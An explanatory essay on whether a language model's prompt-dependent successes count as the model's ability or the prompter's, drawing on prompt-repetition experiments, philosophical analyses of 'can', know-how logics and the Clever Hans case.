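# Whose ability is it? Language models, the people who prompt them, and success that depends on the prompt

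## What an ability claim says, and what a prompt is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A person types a question or an instruction, called the prompt, and the model produces the words that follow. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that the network first learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, and further training on sample conversations then turns it into a usable chatbot. Developers, regulators and users all make claims about what such models can do. These claims face a difficulty that claims about people mostly avoid, because a model usually works from words that someone else chose, and it may fail at a problem with one prompt but solve it with another. A swimmer who can cross a river, by contrast, chooses her own stroke. In this report, the prompter is whoever or whatever chooses the prompt.

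In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) of Google Research gave models a list of fifty names and asked for the twenty-fifth. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, had to answer without reasoning first, and it got the name right 21.33% of the time. When the researchers put the same text in the prompt twice, its accuracy rose to 97.33%.

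The second copy adds no facts or advice, but it helps because a model of this kind processes text from left to right and cannot use later words when processing earlier ones. The names come before the question in the first copy, so the model can use the question to process them only in the second. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops brought no gain, so length alone does not explain the improvement. The researchers designed the names task to show the effect at its strongest, but across seven models and a range of benchmarks, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none.

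A small pilot found an equally steep jump with quite a different change of prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car must be there. Given only the question, the model recommended walking in all twenty runs. Adding an expert role alone did not help, but when Jo also told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it recommended driving in seventeen runs. When Jo instead combined the role with facts about the car, including that it was in the driveway, the model answered correctly in only six. The pilot tested one question on one model, so the exact rates carry little weight, but missing information does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

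With a single copy of the text, Flash-Lite failed nearly four times in five to name the twenty-fifth of fifty names, though it still did better than blind guessing, which would succeed about 2% of the time. Its weights were the same when the text was pasted twice. One could say that it had the ability all along, or that it has the ability only when used by someone who knows to paste the text twice. Choosing between these answers requires some account of what it means to say that a model can do something.

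### Three analyses of "can"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of ability into hypothetical theories, which explain ability in terms of what an agent would do if she tried, modal theories, which explain it in terms of what is possible for her, and a group of newer proposals. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) draws on both of the older families. It rejects three analyses, two of which provide the quickest introduction to its own view.

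On the standard account in linguistics, "S can do X" is true when S's doing X is compatible with the relevant facts. This means that S does X in at least one possible situation where her makeup and surroundings are the same. This condition is too weak. Suppose Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, begs to take her parent's turn, saying, "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Nothing about her arm or the room rules out a bullseye, so the account counts her claim as true, but it is not clearly true. Considering only normal situations doesn't solve the problem, because people can do highly abnormal things. Susie can utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", which is at least as odd for a child as hitting a bullseye.

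The same problem arises for machines. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It has some chance of producing any output, including a correct proof or a good translation. If mere compatibility were enough for ability, UNIFORM would have nearly every ability a text-producing system could have.

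The conditional analysis, which goes back to Hume, sets a stricter condition: S can do X if S would do X on trying. This sorts Susie's two cases correctly. She would say the sentence if she tried, but nobody can be confident that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. But the analysis has counterexamples in both directions. Larry has such a phobia of red candy that nothing could induce him to take a piece. Perhaps he would succeed if he tried, since he would try only if he didn't have the phobia, but it still seems false that he is able to take one. In the other direction, Jones, a skilled golfer, misses an easy shot onto the green. He tried and failed, but it is still natural to think that he was able to make the shot. Some philosophers have replaced the conditional with a disposition to do X when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that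 this account inherits several of the same problems.

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional and change what the agent has to try. On their act conditional analysis, S can do X if there is some practically available action such that S would do X by trying *that* action:

$$\text{“}S \text{ can } X\text{” is true in } c, w \iff \exists A \in \mathcal{A}_{S,c} : X(S) \text{ is true in } c,\, f_c(w, \mathrm{try}(S,A))$$

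Here $c$ is the context in which someone makes the claim, and $w$ is the world, or total situation, that the claim is about. $\mathcal{A}_{S,c}$ is the set of actions practically available to S in that context, and $\exists A$ means that at least one member of the set, $A$, meets the condition that follows. $\mathrm{try}(S,A)$ is the proposition that S tries to do $A$. The function $f_c$ takes $w$ and that proposition and returns the closest world to $w$ in which the proposition is true, which is $w$ itself if S tries $A$ there. $X(S)$ is the proposition that S does X. The action S tries need not be X.

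Because of that last freedom, Jones can count as able to make the shot. Suppose he aimed to the left of a tree and a freak gust carried the ball off. He would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right, so if aiming to the right is in the set, he was able to make it. The same reasoning doesn't help a clumsy golfer, who would probably have missed even if he had aimed at the correct spot. Taking the candy is not a live option for Larry, so it is not in the set, and the claim that he is able to take it is false.

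Much depends on which actions the set $\mathcal{A}_{S,c}$ contains. As a rule of thumb, an action belongs to it if the agent could reasonably choose that action for her purpose. This normally requires her to know that it would work, either from what she knows or given a full description of her situation. The set also changes with the conversation. Suppose John turns down a dinner invitation, saying he isn't able to come because he is going to a movie. His friend Ann replies that he is able to come, since he can just skip the movie. Both remarks sound true when made because the speakers are counting different options, although nothing about John has changed.

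Most claims about models concern standing abilities, such as being able to speak Greek, rather than success at a given moment. For these, Mandelkern and colleagues require that the condition hold in a suitable proportion of normal situations. The suitable proportion depends on the task. For example, the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult shot even if he misses it half the time. A score of 21% or 97% therefore doesn't establish whether a model has an ability until someone has specified which situations are normal.

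### From the prompter's words to the model's output

For a language model, the wording of the prompt is part of the situation. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The core of the model is a mathematical function that takes the list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another procedure converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the end of the list, and the cycle repeats. In a commercial product, the developer may also have put its own text before the user's first message, such as an instruction to be helpful or documentation for a tool. The user may never see this text, so what they type is often only part of what the function receives.

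Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone. They treat everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where a man called Kevin inspects vases for forgeries. They admit that this choice is largely a convention. Their guiding rule is that anything that stays constant across all evaluations of a model may count as part of it, while anything evaluators vary is a background condition. Prompts vary a great deal, so they are not part of the model.

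Within the input, a second line separates the problem from its wording. Take the ability to add two-digit numbers. A query for this ability is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds on it if the output is 57. But a pair of numbers is not yet something a language model can process. It needs a prompting strategy, a rule that turns every query into an input, and the simplest one for addition is

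$$(x, y) \mapsto \text{“What is } x + y\text{?”}$$

Another strategy would turn the same pair into a request for the sum of $x$ and $y$. Most strategies are templates like these, with a slot for the query, though in principle any function from queries to inputs counts as a strategy.

The names experiment fits this scheme. A query $q$ is a list of fifty names together with the number 25. If $s_1(q)$ is the ordinary text, with the list first and the question last, then the doubled prompt is $s_2(q) = s_1(q)\,s_1(q)$. The queries are of the same kind in both conditions, so the 76-percentage-point difference in accuracy is due entirely to the strategy. Jo's experiment is harder to classify. The instruction to write out the task before the action is part of the strategy, but the facts about the parked car could count as either wording or an addition to the problem itself.

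### A prompt is somebody else's act

In the act conditional analysis, S has the options, tries one of them, and does X. All three are true of Jones. With Flash-Lite, a researcher had the choice between one copy and two and tried each, but the model produced the name. There are two ways to make the analysis fit this case.

One way is to treat the prompt as a circumstance, part of the world $w$ in which the model acts. The model's own options are then its possible outputs. Harding and Sharadin suggest in a note that an action is practically available to a text-only model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. This measure is workable, but it departs from the original idea, in which an option counted because the agent could reasonably choose it. The measure also depends on the input. The model is generally more likely to output the right name after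 two copies than after one, so its options grow and shrink with the prompt, and we still have to ask which prompts make up the normal circumstances.

The alternative is to treat the prompt as an option that belongs to someone else. Mandelkern and colleagues came to this by way of elevators. "This elevator is able to carry 3,000 pounds" is a perfectly good ability claim, and elevators do not try to do anything. Their proposal is to let the operator do the trying. The claim that a thing $J$ can do X is then true when, for a suitable proportion of normal agents $R$,

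$$\exists A \in \mathcal{A}_{R,c} : X(J) \text{ is true in } c,\, f_c(w, \mathrm{try}(R,A))$$

$R$ now has the options and does the trying, and $J$ only does X. For example, enough normal operators could load the elevator with 3,000 pounds of freight and press "up", and if they did, the elevator would carry the load.

The phrase "normal agents" causes no trouble for an elevator, because nearly anyone can work out how to load one. When the operator is a person prompting a model, the truth of "Flash-Lite can name the twenty-fifth name" may depend on who counts as normal, since hardly anyone would think of pasting a question in twice.

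Three kinds of prompter are common in practice. An ordinary user types the question as it occurs to her. A skilled specialist knows how the model tends to respond, or knows the subject well enough to put the problem in a form the model can handle. A prompt optimiser is a program that generates and scores many prompts and keeps the best, and it can find a wording that no person would have thought of. Some models also do for themselves part of what a skilled prompter would do for another model. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained to reason before answering often learn to restate the request, and when they told their models to think step by step, giving the prompt twice made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties.

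### Model claims, user claims and three positions

Harding and Sharadin distinguish two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. A model claim has the form "model M is able to do X". A user claim has the form "user U is able to do X using model M". Either can be true without the other. In their example, a model might be unable to create malware, and inexperienced programmers might still be able to create it using that model. Conversely, even if Flash-Lite can find the twenty-fifth name, a user who asks once and trusts the reply cannot reliably find it using Flash-Lite.

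The distinction affects how evaluators should compare models. The team behind HELM, a broad suite of tests, used the same prompting strategies for every model and regarded prompts as a form of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses the two kinds of claim. If the question is what each model can do, each should get the prompts that suit it best. Those who care about user claims can fairly reply that they learn little about the product they have from a score obtained with prompts nobody uses.

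This dispute involves at least three positions on whose ability it is. The first, the model view, is that the ability belongs to the model and the prompt is a condition for showing it. Kevin still has his ability to spot forgeries when someone dims the lights. Cognitive scientists express this as a difference between competence, what a system is capable of, and performance, what it does on an occasion. Millière and Buckner call performance defeasible evidence of competence, since a system can succeed by using a shallow regularity and can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Flash-Lite's unchanged weights support the model view, as does the fact that the second copy added nothing new and so could hardly have put an ability there. The view has more trouble with prompts that do add something. If any prompt can count as just a way to reveal an ability, the model gets credit for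 whatever the prompt supplied. Harding and Sharadin add a condition to their analysis to exclude such cases.

On the pair view, the ability belongs to the model and the prompter together, because neither succeeds without the other. The rule that constant features count as part of the model gives this view some support. If a company sold Flash-Lite in a wrapper that doubled every prompt, the rule would let us call the package a single system, and that system can find the name. It seems arbitrary to say something different when a person doubles the prompt by hand. But a pupil may answer correctly only after a teacher repeats the question, and nobody concludes that they share an ability to answer it. Defenders of the pair view need to explain when outside help is large enough, or of the right sort, to make the helper a part-owner of the ability.

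On the relative view, "M is able to do X" is incomplete until one names a class of prompters. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest something similar for "breakable", which on their proposal involves an unspoken normal agent who does the breaking. A speaker with ordinary users in mind and a speaker with specialists in mind could then give opposite verdicts on Flash-Lite without contradicting each other, as John and Ann did about dinner. The ability still belongs to the model, though only relative to a group, so the view does not turn every claim about a model into a claim about its users. One difficulty is that people often rank models without mentioning any prompter. On the relative view, those rankings either rely on a class that everyone tacitly agrees on or do not yet have a definite meaning.

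## The hundred buttons: an option the agent has but cannot identify

Most users of Flash-Lite could paste their question in twice, but they don't know to do this. Timothy Williamson suggested a simpler case of the same kind to Mandelkern and colleagues. Lizzie stands before buttons numbered 1 to 100. Exactly one wins a prize, and she may press only once. The winning button is number 7, but Lizzie doesn't know that.

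"Lizzie is able to win the prize" does not sound clearly true. The judgement is firmer when more is at stake, so the three philosophers also imagine her on a plane that is losing height fast. One of 100 buttons on the console turns on the autopilot, and the other 99 ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie answers, "I can!" If they learned that she had no idea which button to press, they would rightly blame her for her answer.

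According to Mandelkern and colleagues, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Lizzie is able to win, because the same is true of "If she tried to win, she would." To try to win, she would have to press some button, and nothing in the situation settles which one.

On the other hand, Lizzie can press any button on the grid, including the seventh, which is the one that wins. If pressing the seventh counts as one of her options, the act conditional formula implies that she is able to win.

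### Which actions count

Mandelkern and colleagues avoid this result by letting the set of options depend on the goal. Their rule of thumb counts the actions that an agent could reasonably choose for her purpose, and when the question is whether S can do X, that purpose is X or the avoidance of X. The rule has exceptions. Once someone has acted, speakers almost always count what she did as an option, however unreasonable it was. Lizzie's case turns on one necessary condition. Let $D$ be a description of S's situation. Then

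$$A \in \mathcal{A}_{S,c} \ \text{ only if S knows that, given } D,\ \text{doing } A \text{ brings about } X, \text{ or knows that it brings about } \neg X$$

If the question is whether Lizzie can press button seven, pressing seven meets the condition, because she knows it is a way of pressing seven. Now suppose the question is whether she can win, and $D$ contains only what she knows. She doesn't know whether pressing seven would win or lose, so the set excludes it. The set still includes the bare action of winning the prize, which she trivially knows is a way of winning, and anything she knows would lose, such as walking away. None of these actions would definitely get her the prize if she tried it.

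This is the subjective reading of "able", which the three philosophers take to be the default. On the objective reading, $D$ is a complete description of the relevant facts, including which button wins. Lizzie does know that *if* seven is the winning button, pressing it wins, which is enough to put pressing seven back in the set. So a bystander who knows the wiring can truly say, "Lizzie can win the prize; she just has to push the seventh button."

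A speaker can also change our judgment of what someone is able to do without adding any facts. Matt says that Lizzie is unable to win. Sally replies that Lizzie can push the first button, the second and so on, and that since one of these is the winner, Lizzie can push the winning button. Matt could reasonably back down. On the account of Mandelkern and colleagues, Sally has made each press a goal in its own right, so each now counts as an option. A published prompt may affect readers in the same way. Someone who has just read that Flash-Lite names the right person when the text appears twice will naturally say that its users could have got the name all along, though users who have not read this are no more likely to get it than before.

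Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility* begins with a case much like Lizzie's. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, and intuitively she can't open it. Schwarz explains the conflicting judgments about such cases by an ambiguity in ability claims. On one reading, an accidental success is enough for ability, while the other demands more. He treats the stronger reading as central to questions about what someone ought to do.

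*The Mystery of Agency*, also by Schwarz, uses a medical example to explain why advice needs a stricter list of options. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which. She knows that she can cure him but not how, and she ought to give him drug A. If "cure the patient" were on her list of options, the advice to give drug A would be wrong, because curing him is certain to have the best outcome. Options meant to guide a choice must therefore be described in a way that the person choosing can act on. For the same reason, "use the prompt that works" does not help a user who cannot identify that prompt.

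### Full information does not replace skill

On the objective reading, being able to do something requires more than the possibility of doing it. Mandelkern and colleagues illustrate this with a second game of darts, in which Susie, the small child who hardly ever hits the board, plays against Smith, an expert. Their darts are slightly heavier than usual, and neither of them knows it. An onlooker who does know can truly say that Smith is able to hit a bullseye now, since he only has to allow for the weight. The same remark about Susie is not clearly true, even though it *can happen* that either of them hits a bullseye. Once $D$ includes the weight of the darts, there is a particular throw that would hit if Smith attempted it, but no throw that would definitely hit if Susie attempted it.

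Sometimes the action that would succeed looks like a mistake to the person who needs it. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) describes Mirabel, an excellent darts player who unknowingly sees left and right reversed. When she aims at the left side of the board, she hits the right. It still seems wrong to say she is unable to hit the left side, because she only has to aim right. But she has no reason to aim right when she wants to hit the left, just as a user who wants one name has no obvious reason to supply the list twice.

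Suppose Lizzie presses the seventh button by luck. She tried to win and she won, so on any ordinary conditional analysis she was able to win. The philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected this kind of inference. He said he could not spell "seize" but guessed right half the time, and he did not accept that each correct guess showed he could spell it. Mandelkern and colleagues had described an ability claim as a sort of guarantee that the action is within the agent's control. Mandelkern now argues from people's judgements of probability that ability does not require control, and he admits that the earlier theory did not really link the two. If he is right, the claim that Lizzie is able to win is best treated as very unlikely before she presses, with a probability of about 1% if she would pick at random.

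### Telling Lizzie, and pressing for her

If the bystander now says, "It's seven," then on both readings Lizzie becomes able to win. He has given her a fact she can act on after he leaves, as long as she remembers the number.

Suppose instead that he says nothing and presses the seventh button himself. He was able to win the prize and did, but nobody would offer his success as evidence of what Lizzie can do. As before, she could have won in the objective sense but not clearly in the subjective one.

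In most respects, prompting is more like reaching past Lizzie than like telling her the number. The prompter chooses and enters the wording, and the model has no say in it. An ordinary user is like Lizzie, with many possible wordings and no idea which would work, and a specialist is like the bystander. The model is most like the panel, but a panel needs only a wire to pay out, while a model may need considerable skill to turn a good prompt into a right answer. In that respect it is like Smith with his heavy darts. Some prompts are also partly like a tip. When Jo told Claude to set out the situation and the task before the action, the model received an instruction it could follow.

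Even so, Lizzie could have chosen button seven, whereas a model waiting for a prompt doesn't choose the prompt. This limits what the objective reading can do for a model. Moving from the subjective to the objective reading adds facts to $D$, and an action may then count as an option because the agent would know what it leads to, but the added facts don't give the agent any action that was never hers to take. The bystander's remark is true because Lizzie lacked only a fact. "Flash-Lite can find the name; it just has to double its prompt" is not true in the same way, because however much we add to the description, you are the one who writes the prompt and can double it, not Flash-Lite.

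The same change of subject occurs in the blog post *Ability, control, and chance*, which discusses an elevator that can carry 5,000 kilograms only when the air is between 0 and 1 degrees Celsius. The post leans towards saying that the elevator can carry the load, "but you have to cool down the air". In a conversation where nobody is considering such low temperatures, the claim would be false. An elevator knows nothing, so any subjective reading of the claim has to depend on what its operator knows. If we treat a model the same way, then on the subjective reading, whether Flash-Lite can find the name depends on what its normal prompters know.

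Models that reason before answering are a partial exception, because they write part of the text they work from and so make some of the choices the prompter would otherwise make.

### Two buttons, two states

Logicians who study strategic ability have symbols for the kind of option Lizzie has and for the knowledge she lacks. Naumov and Tao introduce them in *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) with the example of a traveller at a fork in a road. She reads on a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and she must take one of them. She has a way to reach prosperity and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know which road it is.

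Lizzie's panel gives the same structure if it has only two buttons. In state $u$ button 1 wins, and in state $v$ button 2 wins:

| | Press 1 | Press 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State $u$ | prize | no prize |
| State $v$ | no prize | prize |

Suppose the actual state is $u$, which Lizzie ($\ell$) cannot tell from $v$. Let $p$ be the claim that someone has won the prize, and let $S_\ell p$ mean that Lizzie has a strategy for bringing about $p$. Then $S_\ell p$ is true in $u$, where pressing 1 would win, and in $v$, where pressing 2 would win. Since she has a winning strategy in every state she cannot rule out, she knows that she has one, written $K_\ell S_\ell p$.

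$H_\ell p$ means that Lizzie knows *how* to bring about $p$. For this, one and the same choice has to succeed in every state that she cannot rule out. Pressing 1 fails in $v$ and pressing 2 fails in $u$, so $H_\ell p$ is false. The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some":

$$K_\ell S_\ell p:\ \ \forall x \sim_\ell u\ \ \exists s\ \ (s \text{ wins in } x)$$

$$H_\ell p:\ \ \exists s\ \ \forall x \sim_\ell u\ \ (s \text{ wins in } x)$$

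Here $x \sim_\ell u$ means that Lizzie cannot tell $x$ from $u$, and $s$ is a choice of button. With 100 buttons there are 100 states to check, and the result is the same.

If an electrician rewired the panel so that button 1 also won in $v$, Lizzie would know how to win even though she still couldn't tell the states apart. This kind of know-how doesn't require understanding one's situation. A user who doubles every prompt nearly has it. She doesn't need to know which questions benefit, since doubling seldom does harm.

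Naumov and Tao's *Second-Order Know-How Strategies* (2018) distinguishes four positions an agent or group may be in. It may have no strategy, have one without knowing that it does, know that it has one without knowing which, or know which one it is. Lizzie is in the third position, because she knows that some button wins but not which one. If she thought the panel might be unplugged, she would not even know that she had a winning strategy. Many people whose prompt has just failed are in this worse position, because they can't tell whether another wording would work or the model can't do the task.

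The 2018 paper is mainly about a case in which one party knows how another can succeed. A self-driving car $a$ and a self-driving truck $b$ approach an intersection while a car $d$, whose driver has missed a stop sign, heads for the truck. The truck can escape only by speeding up, and it will then collide with $a$ unless $a$ speeds up as well. If $d$ were closer to the intersection, speeding up together would not prevent a crash, but they could avoid one if $a$ kept its speed and $b$ slowed down. Buildings hide $d$ from both $a$ and $b$, so neither can tell which situation they are in. A third self-driving car, $c$, can see $d$ and so knows what they should do. Once $c$ tells them what it has seen, they also know what to do.

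Naumov and Tao write this second-order know-how with two sets of agents:

$$w \Vdash H^{D}_{C}\varphi \iff \exists s \text{ for } D\ \ \forall x \sim_C w:\ s \text{ ensures } \varphi \text{ from } x$$

In this formula, $D$ is the set of agents who would act (earlier it was a description), and $C$ is the set of agents who know what would work. The formula requires the agents in $D$ to have a joint strategy that ensures the goal $\varphi$ in every state that $C$ cannot distinguish from the actual state $w$, whatever the other agents do.

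We write $b$ for the bystander. While he keeps the number to himself, he knows how Lizzie can win and she doesn't, so $H^{\ell}_{b}\,p$ is true and $H^{\ell}_{\ell}\,p$ is false. When he tells her, $H^{\ell}_{\ell}\,p$ becomes true. If he takes her place at the panel instead, the formula for his position is $H^{b}_{b}\,p$, which doesn't include Lizzie.

The formula $H^{r}_{r}\,p$ describes a skilled prompter choosing between wordings, where $r$ is the prompter and the upper letter stands for whoever has the choice. The prompter knows how to succeed with the model, as an operator knows how to work a machine. This differs from Naumov and Tao's example of a teacher who knows how a student can succeed. The teacher's formula, $H^{m}_{r}\,p$ with $m$ for the model, would fit a case where the prompter described several methods and the model picked one.

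These logics also provide a formal version of the pair view, though a very permissive one. Naumov and Tao treat a group as able to tell two states apart if at least one member can. Lizzie and the bystander therefore know how to win as a group, even if he never says a word to her. A group also keeps its know-how when new members join, so if a sleeping stranger were added, the larger group would still know how to win. Anyone who claims that a model and its prompter share an ability needs a further condition that separates members who contribute from those who are merely included.

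Naumov and Tao assume that agents know only what their present state records. In one of their examples, two states look alike to an agent, and the step she takes can lead to only one of them. On arrival she no longer remembers the step, so she can't tell which state she is in. If Lizzie were like this, a tip would help her only while she kept a record of it. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a good wording is lost to the next conversation unless a person or the surrounding software supplies it again.

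Lizzie does have one advantage over many users, because she will see whether the prize arrives. *Shhh! The Logic of Clandestine Operations* (2023) expresses this with the formula $S_C K_C\varphi$, which means that a group $C$ has a strategy after which it will know that $\varphi$ holds. A user who asks for the twenty-fifth name and receives one may have found a prompt that gets the right answer but be unable to tell.

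### Where the options come from

The act conditional analysis and the logics both start from a list of things the agent could do. Kearl and Wallace argue in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* that the analysis gets some cases wrong and leaves this list unexplained.

Kearl and Wallace argue against the subjective reading with the case of Mari, who has the same phobia of red candy as Larry. Her well-meaning therapist has misled her, so as far as she knows, she is no more averse to it than anyone else. When someone offers her a bowl, she could reasonably decide to take a piece, and in the closest situation where she tried, she would succeed. The subjective reading therefore makes her able to take one, although she can't try. Her case is the reverse of Lizzie's, because she identifies an option that she does not have. Kearl and Wallace expect the same problem wherever what people could reasonably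 decide to do differs from what they are able to do. For instance, people can lose some skills by thinking too much about using them, and Kearl and Wallace give the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch as an example.

The objective reading handles Mari's case correctly, since a full description includes her phobia. Kearl and Wallace then turn to abilities that people seem to exercise without trying, a kind of case they take from Barbara Vetter. A skilled running back in American football may slip through a gap in the line without having tried to do anything in particular. A defender of the analysis can reply that he did try but wasn't aware of it. Kearl and Wallace find this plausible at first, but they think it lets too little count as trying. If trying takes so little, being able to try needs its own explanation, and the analysis doesn't provide one.

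They raise the same complaint against a theory in the philosopher David Lewis's posthumously published notes. On that theory, a person is able to do X if some basic action of hers would amount to doing X and she faces no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would prevent her even if things were slightly different. Lizzie seems clearly able to win on this theory, since pressing seven would be winning and nothing stops her from pressing it. But the theory too assumes that we already know which basic actions she can perform.

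How much this matters depends on what the analysis is for. Mandelkern and colleagues say they do not aim to reduce ability to something else, and they acknowledge that facts about ability may affect which actions count as reasonable. Kearl and Wallace accept that a theory of what "can" means may take some such facts for granted, but they object to using it as a theory of what abilities are. For that purpose, they see more promise in accounts that do not try to explain options away, such as John Maier's, which starts from the idea that some actions are simply open to an agent.

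The gap matters little in Lizzie's case, because nobody doubts that she can press a button. With a model, the dispute is about whether the prompt is one of its options. The act conditional analysis cannot settle this, because it can be applied only once the options are listed. The version for elevators has the same problem with its "normal agents". If a prompter counts as normal merely because her prompt succeeded, the word "normal" excludes nobody, and the analysis implies that the model can do anything that some prompt can get out of it.

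## Prompts that carry the answer or the method

Some prompts work only because the prompter has supplied the answer. Psychologists in Berlin ran into this problem in 1904 with a horse called Hans. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and Hans seemed able to add, read, spell and name the weekday of a date. In September, a commission looked for tricks and found none. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reports the experiments that later explained the performances.

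### Questioners who know the answer

Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the right answer with trials in which he did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
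|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Over all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when the questioner didn't. Pfungst put those few correct answers down to chance. In one spelling test, Hans had to indicate each letter by its place in a table. Pfungst knew the places of only "a" and "s", and Hans got only those two letters right.

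The horse was watching the questioner. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to see the hoof better, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. About 25 more tests like this went the same way. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and two of 35 when he certainly could not.

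Hans had a real ability, though it wasn't arithmetic. He reacted within about a third of a second to movements that most onlookers never noticed. Some of the skill was the experimenter's. Hans tapped seven correctly 53% of the time in the first half of Pfungst's tests and 96% in the second half. Pfungst credits this gain to the experimenter, who had been clumsy at first, not to the horse. In the terms introduced for models, the user claim that Pfungst could get a seven using Hans had become true.

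The obvious safeguard is to keep the answer from the prompter and from anyone else present. Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but his keeper, who was there, turned out to know those four. For a language model, the equivalent is to settle the prompt's wording before anyone who can influence it knows the answer.

### "Whatever I ask, output 57"

Harding and Sharadin give an example in which the prompter supplies the answer openly. The prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" gives the right total, but its reply is no evidence that it can add.

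This is awkward for what they take to be the working assumption of most people who evaluate models. On that assumption, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions, including a prompting strategy, under which it reliably does X. Asking for reliability rules out a lucky guess, but it does not rule out dictation. For example, a prompting strategy could supply the total every time:

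$$(x, y) \mapsto \text{“Whatever I ask, output } [x+y]\text{. What is } x + y\text{?”}$$

The square brackets mean that the rule calculates the total and inserts it in the prompt. A model that followed the prompt would get every sum right, but the rule would have done all the addition.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition in the spirit of the conditional analysis. A model $M$ is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions $B$ under which the following holds reliably across queries $q$:

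$$T_{M,B}(q) \rightarrow X_{M,B}(q)$$

$T_{M,B}(q)$ means that the best explanation of the model's output on $q$ is that the output is directed at doing X, and $X_{M,B}(q)$ means that the model succeeds. "Trying" is shorthand for the first condition and doesn't assume that models have intentions. An output can be directed at X and still be wrong. If a model replies "47" to 23 + 34 because it made a mistake in the tens column, it has tried to add and failed.

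To decide what an output is directed at, they look at what happens when the input changes, since a good explanation should predict this. Their test has two parts:

1. The output changes when the tester makes a change that is relevant to X.
2. The output stays the same when the tester makes a change that is irrelevant to X.

For addition, changing one of the numbers is relevant and rephrasing the question is not. Given the plain prompt "What is 23 + 34?", a model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and should still answer 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" When the prompt dictates the answer, replacing 23 with 24 should make no difference, so the output fails the first part. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60. If the model happens to answer 57, the output should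 fail the second part, because replacing the plus sign with "plus" would probably change the number.

The test can also support a rival explanation, that the model is just repeating the number it was told to output. If so, changing "57" in the instruction to another number should change the reply, but changing "output" to "say" should not. These are predictions, not experimental results, but they are easy to check.

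This kind of evaluation discards the outputs that are not directed at X and measures how often the rest succeed. None of the dictated answers would be left to score. Read strictly, "if the model tries, it succeeds" is true of a model that never tries, so the analysis also needs the model to try on a fair share of the queries. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by warning against ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

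The test also needs Pfungst's safeguard. Suppose a questioner who knows the answers changes 3 + 4 to 3 + 5. Hans taps eight instead of seven, and he still gives the same total if the questioner rephrases the sum. He passes both parts because the questioner's head movement changes with the problem. The strategy with the filled-in total can pass in the same way. If the tester runs the rule again for 24 and 34, the dictated number becomes 58 and so does the reply. The tester can detect this only by changing the sum and leaving the dictated number alone.

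Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. A test of behaviour cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the text is relevant, which leaves little to use for the second part. They suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model to find out what it is doing.

### Giving the answer by choosing the wording

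A number that the prompter dictates is visible in the prompt, but she can also supply an answer through her choice of wording, even if none of the wordings she chooses from contains it.

Imagine a model whose answers to yes-or-no questions depend on the wording in a way that has nothing to do with the truth. Each new wording has an even chance of producing "yes" or "no". A prompter who knows the truth may try up to ten wordings per question, and she keeps the first that brings the right reply. She fails only if all ten go wrong, so her chance of success is

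$$1 - 0.5^{10} = 1 - \frac{1}{1024} \approx 99.9\%$$

Over 1,000 questions, she could present about 999 prompts with correct replies, after an average of only about two attempts per question. A prompter who didn't know the answers would get about 500 correct replies, however many wordings she tried, because she would have no reason to stop at one reply rather than another. The model is the same in both cases and has no information about any of the questions, so the first prompter's decision to stop supplies the answer, as the questioner's head movement did.

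The more possible answers there are, the less a prompter can achieve by trying different wordings. If the model picks at random from four options, at least one of ten attempts is right about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). For one name out of fifty, the figure is about 18%, and for a page of correct proof it is practically zero. These figures assume that the replies to different wordings are independent. If most wordings produce the same reply, the later attempts add little.

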